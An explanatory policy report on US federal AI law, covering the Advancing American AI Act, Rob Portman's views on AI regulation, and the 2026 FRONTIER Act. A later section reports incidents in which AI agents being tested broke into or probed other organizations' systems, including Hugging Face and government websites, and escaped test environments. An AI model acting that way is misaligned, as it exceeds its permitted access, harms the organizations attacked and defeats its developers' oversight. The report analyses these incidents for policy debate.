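It is unclear whether OMB ran the four pilots. GAO's September 2025 list of current AI duties includes the December 2025 deadline for getting them working, but does not name the projects or report any progress. OMB declined to meet the auditors and did not comment on their draft. The inventories include many AI projects, some of which might fit the act's categories, but a project counts as one of these pilots only if OMB selected it. OMB had to brief Congress on the pilots every year, so committee staff may know more than the public.

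### The defense and intelligence exemptions

The act doesn't require the Defense Department to produce an inventory, and it exempts the intelligence agencies entirely. The public list therefore leaves out some of the government's most consequential uses of AI. In early 2026, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

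There are good security reasons for secrecy. A list of military AI systems could show an adversary what American forces can detect, which tasks they have automated and which companies to hack. Entries that look harmless alone could reveal a pattern when read together. The Defense Department keeps a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, which GAO's auditors saw.

These reasons are stronger for weapons and spying than for payroll or hospital scheduling, but the act exempts the whole Defense Department. The exemption didn't need to be that broad, because section 7225 already lets any agency withhold sensitive information. Homeland Security and the Justice Department publish inventories under that rule. A narrower exemption would have given the Defense Department more work and some risk of accidental disclosure, but the public would have learned about its ordinary office systems.

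Congress still has some oversight of the intelligence agencies. The same defense bill required yearly classified reports on their adoption of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*.

### A different act with a similar name

The Advancing American AI Innovation Act, the Rosen and Portman bill that Defense One confused with the Advancing American AI Act, created libraries of Defense Department data that private companies can use to develop AI for the military. It became law a year earlier, in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, as Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA* reported. The fiscal 2023 NDAA then required the defense secretary to set up such data repositories, so both bills have provisions in that year's defense law, which adds to the confusion.

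### After 2027

When the contract provision expires in December 2027, OMB can keep the same terms in its memos, but it will no longer have to update them or brief Congress on them. GSA's clause doesn't depend on the provision and could continue. Inventories would depend on Trump's 2020 executive order, which any president can revoke.

There is no clear sign of a 2026 bill to renew these provisions. The closest is a House bill from June 2025, the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*, which covers only training. It would put GSA in charge of the program and open it to more employees, according to Congress.wiki, but it has made no progress since its introduction.

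## Portman's views on competition, federal adoption and regulation

Portman gave his fullest account of his views on AI on December 6, 2023, eleven months after he left the Senate, at the ninth of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI forums, which dealt with national security. *Statements from the Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists other participants including Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023), Portman defended the caucus's record and proposed a way for Congress to approach regulation. He doesn't seem to have published anything comparable since, so these are his views as of 2023.

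### The AI policy cycle

Portman thought AI policy was entering a new phase. The laws of the previous two Congresses had mostly supported research and set rules for the government's own use of AI. Now Congress was debating whether to regulate AI systems beyond existing laws.

Portman suggested that Congress treat its work on AI as a cycle with three steps: promote innovation, direct AI toward productive uses, and reduce the resulting harms. Innovation creates more opportunities to use AI productively. Wider use may expose more people to harm, so Congress needs policies that reduce the harm, but they should not hold back the next round of innovation.

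Suppose researchers find a better way to predict when aircraft parts will fail, and the Air Force adopts it. Mistakes now matter more because more aircraft depend on the software, so the Air Force requires tests. The next improvement can still reach the aircraft quickly if the tests take a month, but crews may have to keep using the older, worse software if they take three years.

The cycle is more useful as a checklist than for settling disputes, because it offers no method for deciding how much innovation to give up to prevent a particular harm. It is also based on the assumption that harm comes mainly from deploying AI. That assumption became a problem in 2026, when AI systems caused trouble while their developers were still testing them.

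Portman believed that Congress had concentrated on innovation and neglected productive uses. He saw little value in AI that improves social media: "more targeted cat videos do not enhance societal well-being". He preferred uses in manufacturing, logistics, health care and national security. As one example, he wrote that doctors were using AI to review mammograms 30 times faster and with 99 percent accuracy. This claim is unreliable because he gave no source, and the figures may be for software that reads doctors' written reports rather than the images.

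### Competing with China

China was the main reason Portman gave for promoting innovation. In May 2019, when he and Heinrich introduced the AI Initiative Act, he said the US should lead by "developing AI technology that prioritizes American values" (Martin, 2019, *Sens. Rob Portman, Martin Heinrich Present National AI Strategy Bill*). By 2023 he was more specific, writing that China intended to be the dominant AI power by 2030 and that in 2019 it had 515 State Key Laboratories, which serve both military and commercial goals. Those laboratories work in many fields, so the number is a poor measure of China's spending on AI.

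Portman's main proposal was the National AI Research Resource, a shared network of computing power and other research tools. He argued that researchers "should not have to work for a Big Tech firm" to pursue a promising idea. He described the resource as already signed into law, but the fiscal 2021 NDAA had only set up the task force to plan it. Later in the same statement, he urged Congress to "finally establish" it through a bill by Heinrich and three other senators.

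The resource now operates within the National Science Foundation, but as of June 2026 Congress had not given it a permanent legal basis. A House draft bill would have done so, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors then introduced a narrower bill without that provision.

Portman also wanted American companies and experts to take a larger part in the international bodies that write technical standards. Organizations linked to China had become active there, and he feared that they would make AI surveillance seem normal. A former US Trade Representative, he criticized the Biden administration for withdrawing American digital trade proposals from World Trade Organization talks. He preferred rules like those in the US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada because he thought they would help American companies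 sell AI abroad.

Those trade rules are in some tension with AI regulation. The agreement with Mexico and Canada limits governments' power to demand a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. That protects American companies from forced disclosure abroad, but broad rules of this kind could make it harder for a government to inspect AI systems before they go on sale.

His last proposal on China was to protect American research. As chairman of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he had led a two-year inquiry into Chinese "talent recruitment programs". He concluded that China had used them since the late 1990s to recruit scientists in the US and obtain research funded by American taxpayers. In 2020 he and the Delaware Democrat Tom Carper introduced the Safeguarding American Innovation Act, which would, among other things, have let the State Department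 refuse visas to people seeking to enter the country to steal emerging technology.

The Senate passed the act as part of a larger competition bill, but it had not become law by December 2023. Its visa power would have needed careful use, because Portman wanted the research resource to draw on America's "unique talent base", which includes many immigrants and would have shrunk if consular officers had refused too many visas.

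### What the government should use AI for

Most of Portman's examples of productive government uses of AI came from the military. AI can predict when ships, aircraft and vehicles need repairs, so they spend less time out of service. It can improve the delivery of supplies, help analysts work through large amounts of intelligence and find weak points in supply chains. In cybersecurity, he wanted AI to support both defenders and attackers by finding new vulnerabilities in networks. These are mostly support tasks, but he also expected AI to make targeting more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

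When the House passed the AI Training Act in 2022, Portman said the government needed to know that the AI it buys "actually works and meets standards for ethics and safety". He said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce’s Understanding* that training would help buyers tell useful systems from useless ones.

In his 2023 statement, he listed this training under reducing harms, along with AI training for the military. A buyer who can recognize a bad system can reject it before it hurts anyone, without a new regulator. But this protects people only from AI that the government buys. For AI in the private sector, Portman relied mainly on existing regulators.

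### Existing powers first

Portman compared AI to steam power and electricity, which have many uses. He argued that a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms" would treat all of AI's uses as one technology and probably regulate too much. The Food and Drug Administration already regulates software that helps diagnose cancer, for example, while discrimination law covers software that screens job applicants. A single AI agency would need expertise in both areas or would have to apply the same rules to very different risks.

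Portman wanted Congress to begin by finding out which uses of AI existing law covers. If an agency had enough power but lacked money or technical staff, he thought Congress should consider providing them. Anyone proposing new powers would have to show that the existing ones fell short, and he wanted Congress to then write the new powers narrowly.

He allowed for several exceptions. Congress might need to clarify who is legally liable when AI causes harm, or require labels on AI tools and services. It might also need structures "to monitor and manage novel risks from the most advanced AI systems". He didn't describe these structures or say whether they should be able to stop a company from releasing a system.

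He was more specific about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. He and Peters had proposed the Deepfake Task Force Act to develop standards for digital provenance, information showing where a picture or video came from and whether anyone has altered it. The Homeland Security Committee approved the bill twice, but it had not become law by the time of the forum.

### The case for overseeing frontier models

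The strongest challenge to Portman's approach concerns frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during testing, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into US and Australian government websites or probed them without permission.

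After the Hugging Face attack, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office. Two of them, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were already working on legislation together.

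In June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) had proposed something for each part of Portman's cycle: the research resource, a review of federal AI adoption, and new duties for frontier developers. The draft would also have directed a Commerce Department center to develop tools to detect and label AI-generated content, work similar to what Portman wanted from the deepfake task force. In return for federal rules, it would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

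The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers only frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's three levels of duties. Developers at each level must also meet the duties of the levels below.

| Level | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
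| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass through a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess safety continuously |

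The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the secretary would have to justify it.

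### Does this meet Portman's test?

The incidents come close to the evidence of a gap that Portman asked for. Aviation and banking regulators can check the AI that airlines and banks use, but neither is responsible for a model that escapes from its developer's test environment. Portman's point that AI has many uses strengthens this argument, because a flaw in one frontier model can affect every industry that relies on it.

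In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about recent incidents and their safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its existing powers let it investigate whether the companies misled their customers. But it is acting after the incidents, and consumer protection law is poorly suited to cases where the victim is another company or a foreign government.

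Waiting for proof is also riskier with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than with an ordinary product. Regulators can learn from an ordinary product's early accidents and then tighten the rules, but with such a model, the first clear proof of a gap in the rules might be a disaster. Compulsory audits and incident reports would give Congress evidence sooner, and they fit the exception Portman made for monitoring advanced systems. Emergency orders go further, and his statement doesn't make clear whether he would accept them.

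His warning about badly designed powers still applies, because the FRONTIER Act has weaknesses. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill might miss dangerous models that developers learn to train with less computing power. The largest developers would also hire the organizations that assess them, which would give those organizations a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to limit this through licensing and a yearly GAO report on the assessors' independence.

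The bill would also make the emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier audits and incident reports. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, had defended the June draft's limits on state laws in terms close to Portman's. In the lawmakers' statement announcing that draft, which FedScoop quoted, she said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty sets of state rules.

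### Where the debate stands

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 other AI bills or versions of them, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. No senator objected when the AI Training Act passed in 2021, but that bill put no duties on AI companies.

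The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls and independent auditors.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on a bill without Republican help. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, called for outside evaluation of AI models and suggested a Senate select committee on AI in a letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Such a committee would have formal powers and its own resources, unlike the caucus that Portman co-founded. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, has not taken a position on a dedicated AI committee, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).
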